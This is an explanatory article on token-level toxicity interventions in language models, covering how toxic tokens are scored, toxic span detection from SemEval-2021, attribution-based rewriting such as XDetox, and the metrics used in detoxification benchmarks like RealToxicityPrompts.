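# Token-level toxicity interventions in language models

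## What does it mean to call a token toxic?

Token-level toxicity interventions are methods for reducing abusive language in language models' output. They act on tokens, the small units of text a model produces, rather than on complete messages. A developer can use them to make an insulting word less probable before the model generates it, to cut an answer short, or to find the few words that make a finished sentence offensive.

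In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from web text and had five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, continue them. Many of the openings were not toxic. When a model continued each of these 25 times, it produced at least one toxic continuation for 44 to 60 percent of them, depending on the model.

Any token-level intervention needs a way to tell which tokens are toxic, but the field uses the term "token toxicity" loosely. People judge whether a comment is rude, and a token is rarely a whole comment, so a token's toxicity has to be derived from the toxicity of a longer text. Researchers do this in at least four ways, which can give very different numbers for the same token.

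### How a language model writes

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. As an illustration, "nincompoop" might become "n", "inc", "omp" and "oop", though tokenizers differ.

The model then writes one token at a time. It takes the prefix, meaning the prompt and everything written so far, and computes from it a list of numbers, the hidden state h. A final matrix W turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary: ℓ = Wh, in the notation of Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, a method for repairing toxic behaviour in a model's weights. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

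p(v) = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ_u exp(ℓ_u)

Here v is one possible next token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the prefix and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at these steps. At each step, the model picks a token based on what precedes it, because the rest of the text does not exist yet. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) identifies this as the central difficulty, since many properties that people care about depend on the entire text.

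### Toxicity and harmfulness

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 for publishers and moderators, gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how it became the standard tool of toxicity research. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026.

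Other researchers define toxicity differently. The rating guide in *CausalDetox* (2026) includes threats, harassment and the explicit glorification of violence, and a threat can be worded politely.

Harmfulness is broader than toxicity. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for chatbots, divides harm into 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, defamation and financial advice without a disclaimer. Polite instructions for committing fraud are harmful in this sense but not toxic.

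Toxicity overlaps with harmfulness but is not simply one part of it. An answer breaks the benchmark's rule on hate only if it demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics. It may demean them for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history, so plenty of ordinary rudeness would pass.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) scored the same English texts with Perspective, which measures toxicity, and with Llama Guard, a guard model (a separate classifier that judges prompts and answers for safety). The two sets of scores had a high correlation of 0.78, but about two fifths of the variation in one was unexplained by the other. Where they disagreed most, Perspective was better at catching explicit abuse and Llama Guard at catching subtle unsafe content. A token's score reflects whatever the underlying classifier measures, so a low toxicity score does not show that an answer is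 safe.

### Four scores for one token

Let f be a function that scores a whole text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). It could be Perspective, another classifier or the average judgment of human raters. Everything below also applies if f is a harmfulness classifier.

The contribution score of token i in a finished text is f(text) minus f(text without token i), where f is the toxicity score. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, remove or mask each token in turn and label it toxic if the toxicity score drops by at least a fixed threshold. The contribution is negative when removing a token raises the toxicity score, as with "not" in "you are not an idiot".

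The prefix score applies f to the text up to and including token i, as if that text were complete. Hsu and colleagues scan a continuation with this score and mark the first position where it passes a threshold as the onset of toxicity.

The forecast score is the expected value of f for the finished text, given the prefix. Computing it exactly requires multiplying the toxicity of every possible continuation by its probability and adding up the results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10^94 continuations. Researchers therefore approximate the score, either by sampling some completions, called rollouts, and averaging their scores, or by training a classifier to predict the outcome from the prefix alone.

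Yang and Klein (2021) took the second approach in *FUDGE*, a method for controlling generated text. They cut each training text at every position and paired each resulting prefix with the label of the complete text. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier of whole texts cannot simply do this job, because predicting a property that a text will have later is a different task from recognising one that it has now.

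A token's candidate score is the forecast if that token comes next. The average candidate score across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probability for each token, equals the forecast before the next token is chosen.

Some methods use a probability instead of an expected score. *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes a rule by Cao and colleagues that makes a token less likely in proportion to the chance that it leads to an undesired finished text. They call a prefix a "dead end" if it leads to such a text with at least a set probability.

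An example shows how far apart the four can lie. All the numbers in it are invented. A model has written "Our new manager is" and has three possible next tokens:

- "kind", with probability 0.5 and a candidate score of 0.04
- "a", with probability 0.3 and a candidate score of 0.20
- "full", with probability 0.2 and a candidate score of 0.50

The figure for "full" comes from its three possible endings. "Full of himself" has probability 0.5 and toxicity 0.62, "full of hot air" has probability 0.3 and toxicity 0.60, and "full of ideas" has probability 0.2 and toxicity 0.05. Suppose the model picks "full" and completes the sentence as "Our new manager is full of himself".

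| Score for the token "full" | Calculation (invented numbers) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | f("Our new manager is full of himself") − f("Our new manager is of himself") = 0.62 − 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Prefix | f("Our new manager is full") | 0.03 |
| Forecast, just before the choice | 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Candidate | 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.50 |

"Full" is a harmless word, and the text that ends with it is also harmless, so the prefix score is 0.03. But "full" raises the forecast from 0.18 to 0.50, because most of the possible continuations are now insults. A monitor that relied on the prefix score would not flag anything until "himself" appeared. Only the contribution score depends on what comes after the word. If the sentence had ended in "ideas", the contribution of "full" would have been close to zero, and its other three scores would have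 been the same.

Real models behave like this. Gehman and colleagues found 327 openings that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation (0.9 or more) from every model they tested, including the ones they had tried to detoxify. Many of these openings were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". Yang and Klein saw the same mechanism in a harmless setting. When steered towards the topic of space, their system wrote "mysterious ship" because the phrase led easily to the target word "Earth", even though "ship" was not a target word itself.

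The forecast and candidate scores also depend on the model and its decoding method. Under greedy decoding, each candidate has only one continuation, so the average is just that continuation's score. Hsu and colleagues use this single score to classify alternative tokens. After finding the position responsible for a toxic passage, they substitute each of the model's most probable alternatives there, decode again and score the result. They put alternatives that leave the text toxic in a set to suppress and the rest in a set of acceptable replacements.

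### Why a word list cannot supply these scores

A list of bad words assigns each word a single value, whatever the sentence, and more refined versions do the same with numerical scores. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) ranks tokens by log-odds, a measure of how much more often a token appears in texts of one class than in the rest. The highest-ranked tokens in its lists include "Thanks", "why" and "'t", the end of words like "don't".

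That last token, "'t", usually signals a negation, and its effect on toxicity depends on what it negates. "You aren't an idiot" and "you are an idiot" both contain the listed word "idiot", but only the second is an insult. Quotation causes a similar failure, because "she complained that he had called her an idiot" reports an insult without making one. Ghosh and colleagues explicitly allow for such cases in their benchmark, where characters in a story may say things that the chatbot may not say in its own voice.

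The tokenizer may also split a listed word into several tokens. If it splits "nincompoop" into four, none of them matches the entry on the list. Banning one of them, "inc", would block the insult, but also any harmless word that contains that token.

Insults made of ordinary words, such as "not the sharpest tool in the box", are probably the hardest case, because they contain no word to put on the list. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) calls this implicit hostility and names euphemism, sarcasm and metaphor among its devices. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that toxic meaning often emerges only from the complete continuation.

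Gehman and colleagues set GPT-2's probability of generating any word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero. The share of non-toxic openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell only from 48 to 43 percent. The scorer f can share some of a word list's weaknesses, since Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too much on swearwords.

Fixed token values can still be useful. Weng and colleagues give each token in the vocabulary one weight between 0 and 1, and they multiply the weights of all the tokens in a text to estimate the probability that it is non-toxic. On a logarithmic scale, each token therefore makes the same contribution in every text, even though negation and quotation can change its effect. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that real attributes do not factor so cleanly. But they combined the weights with a hidden Markov model, a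 simple statistical model of sequences, which they had fitted to imitate the language model and used to look ahead to possible continuations. The combination was better at detoxification than methods with neural classifiers, including FUDGE. Even a crude scorer seems to be useful when combined with a forecast of the text to come, though the weights alone could not have supplied that forecast.

### Four points of intervention

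Developers can act earliest during training, by changing the model's weights so that toxic tokens receive lower logits from the start. Gehman and colleagues did this by training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text; Hsu and colleagues edit the weights at positions they select using their scores. Weng and colleagues object that retraining a large model for each new property is expensive and can make its prose less fluent or less varied.

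Steered decoding changes the probabilities of the next token during generation, without changing the model's weights. It requires the candidate score, which must take little compute because the system needs it for many tokens at every step. Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most probable candidates.

A developer can also stop the answer without changing the token probabilities. A streaming monitor, a guard model that judges text as it appears, ends the answer when a prefix score or a forecast score passes a limit. A limit on the prefix score takes effect once the offensive words have appeared. A limit on the forecast score can stop the answer earlier, but it will sometimes cut off a sentence that would have ended harmlessly in "ideas".

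The last possibility is to rewrite a finished text. All the words are available, so contribution scores can show which to replace. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025) places such remedies in a post-processing phase, after data collection, fine-tuning and prompting. Rewriting protects readers only if it happens before they see the text, so it suits comments awaiting publication better than chatbot answers that appear word by word.

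## Which words make a finished text toxic?

To repair a toxic sentence without rewriting all of it, an editor has to find the words that make it toxic. Researchers either ask people to mark those words or calculate each word's contribution to a classifier's score for the whole text. The two methods often yield different words, and some insults contain no toxic word.

### The SemEval test

The founding test for this problem was a 2021 competition at SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing. For *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) selected comments that a majority of raters had already judged toxic. The comments came from Civil Comments, an archive of more than two million reader comments from a start-up that closed in 2017. Up to seven raters per comment then highlighted the word sequences that made it toxic. Raters who thought a comment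 was harmless, or that all of it should be highlighted, ticked a box instead of highlighting anything.

A character counts as toxic if most raters highlighted it, and a toxic span is an unbroken run of such characters. Most spans in the training data are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times. On a first sample of 35 posts, the raters' agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement stayed above 0.55 in larger samples, which Pavlopoulos and colleagues consider reasonably high for a subjective task.

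Of the 7,939 training posts, *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a report by one of the competing teams, counts 485 with no toxic span. The majority vote may partly explain this. One test post without a span reads "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." Suppose one of three raters highlights "despicable", another highlights "piece of trash" and the third ticks the box for the whole comment. No character then has two votes, so an obviously insulting post ends up with no span.

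The competition scored systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of the marked characters that are in the raters' span) with recall (the share of the raters' span that the system marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One training post is "You're just silly." The raters' span is the word "silly", characters 12 to 16 counting from zero. If a system marks "just silly", five of its ten characters are correct, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Marking all 18 characters would give an F1 of 0.43, and marking nothing would give 0.

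A system's final score is its average over all posts. When the raters' span for a post is empty, a system gets 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks any character. Many systems did badly on these posts because they marked something anyway. The test posts average 0.92 spans each, so at least about 8 percent of them have no span, compared with 6 percent of the training posts.

### Ways to find the words

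Ninety-one teams took part, and the best reached an F1 of 70.8 percent. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also collected the scores of simpler methods on the same test posts.

| Method | Learns from marked spans? | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marking characters at random | No | 12.2 |
| Deleting words and rescoring | No | 38.3 |
| Attention weights | No | 49.7 to 50.1 |
| LIME | No | 58.9 to 59.2 |
| SHAP | No | 59.9 |
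| Best word list | Yes | 65.0 |
| Median team | Mostly | 67.6 |
| Best team | Yes | 70.8 |

The best word list contained words that were common inside the training spans and rare outside them. It scored less than six points below the winner and had higher precision. Adding related words from a dictionary raised its recall but lowered its F1. Other lists scored as little as 33 percent. The small gap between such a simple method and the winner suggests that the competition mostly tested whether systems could recognize common insults.

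Most teams used sequence tagging, in which a neural network gives each token one of three labels: B for the beginning of a toxic span, I for the inside and O for everything else. If the raters marked "complete idiot" as toxic in "what a complete idiot", the correct labels would be O, O, B, I. Many teams added a conditional random field, a layer that scores the whole sequence of labels and so discourages impossible sequences, such as those with an I straight after an O.

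Instead of labelling each token, a network can predict where a toxic span starts and ends. Chhablani, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, tried both designs with the same underlying model. Labelling tokens scored 68.6 percent, and predicting endpoints scored 65.6 percent. Their models tended to mark too much text as toxic, and the researchers got their best result, 69.0 percent, by keeping only the characters that three saved versions of a tagger agreed on. The winning team combined two taggers with an endpoint predictor and took a majority vote on each character.

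Attribution methods need no marked spans. They take a classifier trained only on labels for whole comments, calculate how much each word contributed to its decision, and mark the words above a threshold. The scores that take the least computation are attention weights, which some networks use to combine information from different words. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) states the assumption that the words a toxicity classifier learns to focus on are the toxic spans. The F1 was about 50 percent, so this assumption is at best partly true.

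Gradient attribution measures how much the toxicity score f would change if a token's input vector changed slightly. This can fail when the classifier is already certain, because a small change to even the decisive word then has almost no effect. Integrated gradients, which Chhablani and colleagues used to inspect their models, avoid the problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input b to the real input x:

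attribution of token i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f(b + t(x − b)) dt

The token attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), the text's score minus the blank's score. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report no F1 for a gradient method.

Deleting a word and rescoring the text is the most direct way to measure how much the word contributes to toxicity, but it did worst. A likely reason is that toxic words can be redundant. Suppose a classifier gives "You are a silly, stupid man" a score of 0.92 (all numbers in this example are invented). The score is 0.90 without "silly", 0.80 without "stupid", and 0.06 without either. Deletion gives "silly" a contribution of only 0.02 and "stupid" 0.12, because either word alone keeps the score high. Singh and colleagues also label tokens by deletion, so their method has the same weakness.

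SHAP deals with redundancy by averaging a word's effect over the possible orders of adding the words. "Silly" adds 0.74 if it comes first and 0.02 if "stupid" is already there, for an average of 0.38. The average for "stupid" is 0.48. The two averages add up to the entire difference between 0.92 and 0.06. LIME removes many random sets of words, fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, and uses each word's coefficient as its contribution.

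The scores in the table are not directly comparable because the teams tested the methods on different classifiers. They used deletion and attention to explain an older kind of network, LIME to explain simple linear classifiers, and SHAP to explain BERT, a much stronger language model, so some of SHAP's advantage may come from BERT.

### What an attribution explains

An attribution shows which words raised a classifier's score, and these may differ from the span a person would mark as offensive. If a classifier's training comments mention a religious group mostly in insults, the classifier may learn to treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity. A perfectly accurate attribution would then highlight "Muslim" in "my neighbours are Muslim". This helps a developer correct the classifier, but an editor who deleted the word would remove nothing offensive.

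Span detectors trained on human marks can have similar biases. According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021) noticed in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* that systems label racial and ethnic terms in biased ways, following patterns in both the marked spans and the pretraining text. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024), which applies attribution to rewriting, warns that an inaccurate classifier gives unreliable explanations.

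Models also miss words that readers notice. In a Hindi example from *X-MuTeST* (2026), a human annotator marked the expressions for "dog", "to bark" and "to feel offended", but language models picked out only the first of these. A low F1 against human spans could therefore mean either that the attribution method misidentified the words the classifier relies on, or that it identified them correctly and the classifier relies on the wrong words.

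The words that human annotators mark also need interpretation. HateXplain, a 2021 dataset by Mathew and colleagues, labels social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal and records the annotators' rationales, the words they based their decisions on. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau point out that a rationale can include the name of the group under attack. The name is good evidence that a post is hateful, but it is not itself an insult.

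### Rewriting the marked words

*XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution to rewrite toxic sentences. After a toxicity classifier processes a sentence, DecompX traces each token's contribution to the prediction through the layers of the network. XDetox then masks every token whose contribution is above a threshold, which Lee and colleagues set between 0.15 and 0.25 depending on the dataset. In their example, "An ugly life for an ugly man", it masks both instances of "ugly".

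To fill the gaps, XDetox uses MARCO, an earlier rewriting method that combines three language models: a general one, one trained on non-toxic text and one trained on toxic text. For each gap, MARCO combines their logits:

z = z_general + α₁ · z_non-toxic − α₂ · z_toxic

Lee and colleagues set α₁ between 4.25 and 5 and α₂ to 1.5, so a word scores well if it is likely under the non-toxic model and unlikely under the toxic one. XDetox produces three candidate sentences this way, applies DecompX to each and keeps the one with the lowest total contribution to toxicity. The example becomes "An amazing life for an ordinary man".

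Lee and colleagues tested XDetox on blog posts about everyday prejudice (Microaggressions), biased or offensive online posts (Social Bias Frames), hate speech that people wrote to get past classifiers (DynaHate) and 10,000 toxic comments from a Jigsaw competition. They measured toxicity with Perspective.

| Test set | Original toxicity | After MARCO | After XDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions | 0.258 | 0.141 | 0.105 |
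| Social Bias Frames | 0.342 | 0.178 | 0.139 |
| DynaHate | 0.555 | 0.261 | 0.197 |
| Jigsaw | 0.738 | 0.294 | 0.189 |

Both methods fill gaps in the same way, so XDetox's advantage comes from better masking and from choosing among candidates, with masking contributing most. Without the choice among candidates, toxicity on the Jigsaw comments was still only 0.200.

Human raters favored XDetox less strongly. In most comparisons, they preferred it a little under half the time and the rival method about 40 percent of the time, and they rated the rest as ties. Their agreement on toxicity was modest, with a kappa of 0.43.

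The rewrites often change the meaning. XDetox turned a complaint that diversity had ruined a country into the claim that diversity had made it great. Such a rewrite keeps most of the words, so it scores high on textual similarity even though it reverses the opinion. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that rewrites sometimes lose the original meaning despite high scores for preserving content.

Rewriters trained on parallel data do not need to locate toxic words. ParaDetox, which Logacheva and colleagues introduced in 2022, pairs toxic sentences with neutral versions, and a model trained on it learns to turn the toxic version into the neutral one. Lee and colleagues applied XDetox to this dataset without further training. On a combined score for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency, XDetox got 0.69, the ParaDetox model 0.68 and COUNT, a later rewriter, 0.74. The human rewrites got 0.66, lower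 than all three systems, so the score is a poor guide to small differences between the systems.

The main drawback of parallel data is that someone has to produce the pairs for every language. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) adds pairs in German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic. Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko (2025) generated synthetic data for a competition covering 15 languages (*nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025*). They trained their rewriter to detect toxic tokens as well as rewrite text, using labels from multilingual word lists.

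*DetoxLLM* (2024), another system that learns from pairs, also explains why the input is toxic. Some of its sample explanations identify a phrase, such as "shut up". Others give only "offensive language and a personal attack", which would fit almost any insult and so gives an editor little help.

Even perfect spans may not be the best guide to rewriting. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had one language model rewrite 60 texts twice, once when given the harmful spans and told to change only those, and once when free to rewrite the whole sentence. Half of the texts came from HateXplain, with the annotators' rationales as the spans. When 31 people compared the results, they favoured the free rewrite for 39 texts and the span-guided one for 15, with no clear winner for six.

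People who chose the free rewrite most often said the guided one was still too toxic, while those who chose the guided rewrite mostly said the free one had changed too much. On the texts Park classed as strongly toxic, the two approaches were almost tied, 14 to 13, but on the mild ones free rewriting won 26 to 1. Park assigned these classes without independent validation, and the prompts differed in both instructions and spans, so the study cannot show that the spans themselves made the rewrites worse, though it does show that removing the marked words can leave the insult in place.

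### Newer datasets and other languages

For their TRuST dataset, Atil and colleagues had students relabel 11,498 texts from five existing collections. SpanBERT, a relatively small model that they trained on these labels, found toxic spans with an F1 of 0.70. General-purpose language models without this training did worse: GPT-4o reached 0.65, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.53 and o4-mini 0.49. GPT-4o found 79 percent of the toxic words, but only 55 percent of the words it marked were toxic. Claude found only 45 percent of the toxic words, but 66 percent of the words it marked were toxic.

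The 0.70 matches the best SemEval result, but the texts and the scoring differ, so the match does not show that progress has stopped. The score may also be inflated. In about a third of the toxic texts, the annotators marked the entire sentence, and most models did much better on these texts than on those with shorter spans. A mark that covers the whole sentence does not help an editor decide what to change. The language models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

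Models now produce much of the annotation. Atil and colleagues used their best classifiers, including SpanBERT, to label a further 287,000 texts. *ToxiTrace* (2026), which works on Chinese, takes the words that most affect a classifier's prediction and uses a language model to correct the span boundaries. Model annotation is far cheaper than human annotation, but a detector trained on it can reproduce the labeling model's mistakes.

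*MUTEX* (2026) applies SemEval's B, I and O labels and character-level F1 to Urdu. Language coverage remains uneven, and Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) note in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that definitions of harm vary between cultures. Spans marked as toxic in one language may therefore be a poor guide to toxicity in another, even with a good translation.

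### Insults without a toxic word

Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs note that toxicity sometimes comes from a whole expression, whereas span detection relies on toxicity being located in specific words. In "He is not the sharpest tool in the box", deleting "not" turns the insult into a compliment, so a method that tests words by deleting them would label "not" as toxic. A rewriter that then replaced "not" would produce praise the writer never intended.

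A human annotator can mark a whole expression as toxic, but systems trained mostly on single words handle multi-word spans badly. Many SemEval systems tended not to mark words like "of" and "and" inside a longer insult. Pavlopoulos and colleagues say that detecting long, uncommon spans is far from solved.

*Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* is more optimistic, arguing that attribution can also locate sarcasm and cultural references because modern classifiers capture more than vocabulary. Lee and colleagues give one supporting example, a sentence about a man who dislikes girls of a particular race. XDetox changed it to say that he "doesn't like to talk to girls", which removes the racial prejudice but makes a different claim about him.

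Even people have trouble locating implicit hate. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022 and had three native speakers mark the shortest passage that justified each hate label. The annotators agreed less on implicit spans (kappa 0.44) than on explicit ones (0.64).

Implicit spans in ParsHate are longer than explicit ones and often cover a whole clause. Named entities, such as politicians or historical figures, appear in 43 percent of implicit spans and 13 percent of explicit ones. Cultural and historical references were the most common form of implicit hate, and annotators often disagreed about them because some recognised allusions that others missed. Masking a politician's name in such a tweet would remove its subject but could leave the hostility untouched.

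Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, distinguish between comments that state something offensive in harmless words and comments that say one thing while implying another. An annotator can mark the offensive statement in the first kind, but the second kind leaves it unstated. For their dataset of Reddit threads in six languages, they therefore had annotators write out the main toxic implication before marking the words for its subject and content.

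Even when all three annotators found a toxic implication, their agreement on what type it was averaged only 0.24. Schouten and colleagues examined 47 English comments more closely and found that many of the differences came from annotators choosing different, equally valid implications rather than from real disagreement. Such a comment can have several correct sets of spans, and an F1 score based on one of them would penalise a system for finding another.

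## What do detoxification benchmarks measure?

Benchmarks for detoxifying language models measure the toxicity of whole continuations, so nobody has to mark individual toxic words. Researchers have a model continue a set of prompts, score each continuation with a toxicity classifier, and compare the scores with and without an intervention. The prompts often come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020.

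### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, about 8 million English documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They kept sentences of 64 to 1,024 characters and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. Only 2.1 percent of the documents in the corpus score 0.5 or more, so a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. They instead drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal-width toxicity bands between 0 and 1.

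RealToxicityPrompts splits each sentence in half and scores the halves separately. The first halves serve as prompts and average 12 tokens. Half of the full sentences are toxic by design, but only 22 percent of the prompts are, because the abuse in a sentence usually falls in one half or the other.

For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens each. The classifier scores each continuation without the prompt, so an insult in the prompt does not count against the model. However, the classifier can also miss an insult that starts in the prompt and ends in the continuation. If the prompt ends in "our new manager is full of" and the model adds "himself", the classifier receives only "himself".

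### The worst of several continuations

Gehman and colleagues summarise the scores in two numbers. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) takes the most toxic continuation of each prompt and averages these maxima over all prompts. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. With N prompts, k continuations of each, and f(c_{p,i}) as the toxicity of continuation i of prompt p:

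EMT = (1/N) Σ_p max_i f(c_{p,i})

TP = (number of prompts p for which max_i f(c_{p,i}) ≥ 0.5) / N

In 2020, the smallest version of GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. GPT-2 had no safety training, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

Here is a small example with two prompts and four continuations of each. The continuations and scores are invented.

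| Prompt | Continuations and their toxicity | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| "The new referee is" | "from Leeds" 0.03; "a complete clown" 0.70; "younger than the last one" 0.05; "not very good" 0.22 | 0.70 |
| "My brother's cooking is" | "better than mine" 0.04; "an acquired taste" 0.10; "rubbish" 0.42; "always late" 0.08 | 0.42 |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.70 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.56. Only the first prompt has a continuation above the threshold, so toxicity probability is 1/2 = 0.50. Both numbers look high given that only one of the eight continuations was toxic. The average of all eight scores, which some papers report as average toxicity, is 0.21.

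Both metrics also depend on how many continuations the researcher samples. If the researcher had drawn only two of the four continuations for each prompt, expected maximum toxicity would be 0.34 and toxicity probability 0.25, averaged over all possible pairs. With one continuation per prompt, they would be 0.21 and 0.13. The model is the same in each case, but each extra sample is another chance to draw a toxic continuation such as "a complete clown", and it can raise the maximum but never lower it.

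If each continuation of a prompt has the same independent probability q of being toxic, the probability that at least one of k continuations is toxic is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 0.02, this is 18 percent with 10 continuations, 40 percent with 25 and 87 percent with 100. Gehman and colleagues measured the effect of sample count in GPT-2 by generating text without a prompt. The expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100.

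The number of samples affects comparisons between methods. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, a slow steering method. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, 0.17, followed by further training on non-toxic text at 0.23. By the formula above, PPLM's result could have been as high as 0.37 with 25 samples, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

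Sampling settings also vary. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) takes the maximum toxicity score over three continuations at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, and a value this low makes the model choose the most probable token almost every time. The three continuations are therefore probably almost identical, and their maximum score is probably close to their average. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* uses ten continuations at a temperature of 0.7 and lets each run to 512 tokens, which leaves far more room for an insult than 20 tokens do.

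The choice of metric can reverse a model's ranking. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* found that, in languages with plenty of online text, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity of six multilingual models (0.197) but the lowest toxicity probability (0.264). This may be because its continuations of a given prompt resemble one another, so the toxic ones are concentrated on fewer prompts.

Readers also have to check what a metric's name refers to. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as the average score of the outputs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports the highest score in the whole test, which tends to rise with the number of test samples.

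Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, report that their steering method, LTLA, reduces a toxicity figure for GPT-2 Large from 0.254 to 0.015. They call this figure average toxicity in one place, maximum toxicity in another and a probability in their full table of results. It must be the probability, because FUDGE's figure is 0.371 but its expected maximum toxicity is only 0.302, and average toxicity cannot be higher than expected maximum toxicity.

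### Bland and broken text

Papers report fluency and diversity alongside toxicity because a model can get an excellent toxicity score by writing useless text. It could repeat a harmless phrase such as "is a matter of opinion", which lacks diversity, or write nonsense such as "lamp seven of Tuesday green", which lacks fluency.

Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, shows how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens x_1 to x_n:

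perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The word salad about the lamp would have a very high perplexity.

The usual measure of diversity is distinct-n (dist-n), the number of different sequences of n tokens divided by the total number of such sequences. If each word is a token, "it is nice and it is nice" contains six pairs of neighbouring words, of which four are different, so its dist-2 is 0.67. If a model completes 25 prompts with "is a matter of opinion" every time, its output contains 100 pairs but only four different ones, so its dist-2 is 0.04. This useless model would look good if judged by perplexity alone, because the perplexity of its output would probably be low.

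The results that Yidou-Weng and colleagues give for GPT-2 Large show why both measures are necessary.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| GeDi (steering) | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| FUDGE (steering) | 0.302 | 0.371 | 13.0 | 0.78 |
| DPO (training) | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| LTLA (steering) | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.8 | 0.85 |

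GeDi more than doubles perplexity, a sign of awkward or broken text. FUDGE and DPO have lower perplexity than GPT-2, but their text is less varied. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suspect that these models have collapsed into a narrow range of safe phrases. LTLA has the lowest toxicity in the table and stays close to GPT-2 in perplexity and variety.

The comparison with untreated GPT-2 needs some caution. In the full version of the table, PPLM (0.520) and further training on non-toxic text (0.428) both have a higher expected maximum toxicity than untreated GPT-2, but Gehman and colleagues found that both methods reduced it substantially. The rows may well come from experiments with different settings or different versions of Perspective, whose scores change over time. If so, GeDi's small improvement over GPT-2 is little evidence that GeDi reduces toxicity.

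Perplexity can also measure two different things. Yidou-Weng and colleagues measure the perplexity of the text that the treated model writes. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) does too, using a separate multilingual model to score each continuation. Gehman and colleagues instead measure how well the treated model predicts ordinary web text. Further training on non-toxic text raised this perplexity only from 18.0 to 18.6. Singh and colleagues do the same with Wikipedia text. A model can pass this second test and still write dull continuations, because the test doesn't evaluate them.

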